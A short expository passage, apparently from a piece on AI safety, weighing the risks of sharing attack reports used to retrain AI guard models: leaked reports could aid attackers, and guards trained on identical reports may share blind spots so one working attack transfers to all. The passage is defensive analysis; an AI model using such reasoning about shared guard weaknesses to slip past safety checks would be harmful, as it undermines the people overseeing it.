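Sharing attack reports also carries risks. If a report detailed enough for retraining leaks, attackers may be able to use it too. And if every company trains its guards on the same reports, the guards may become more alike. They would all stop the reported attacks, but any attack that still worked on one would be more likely to work on all of them.
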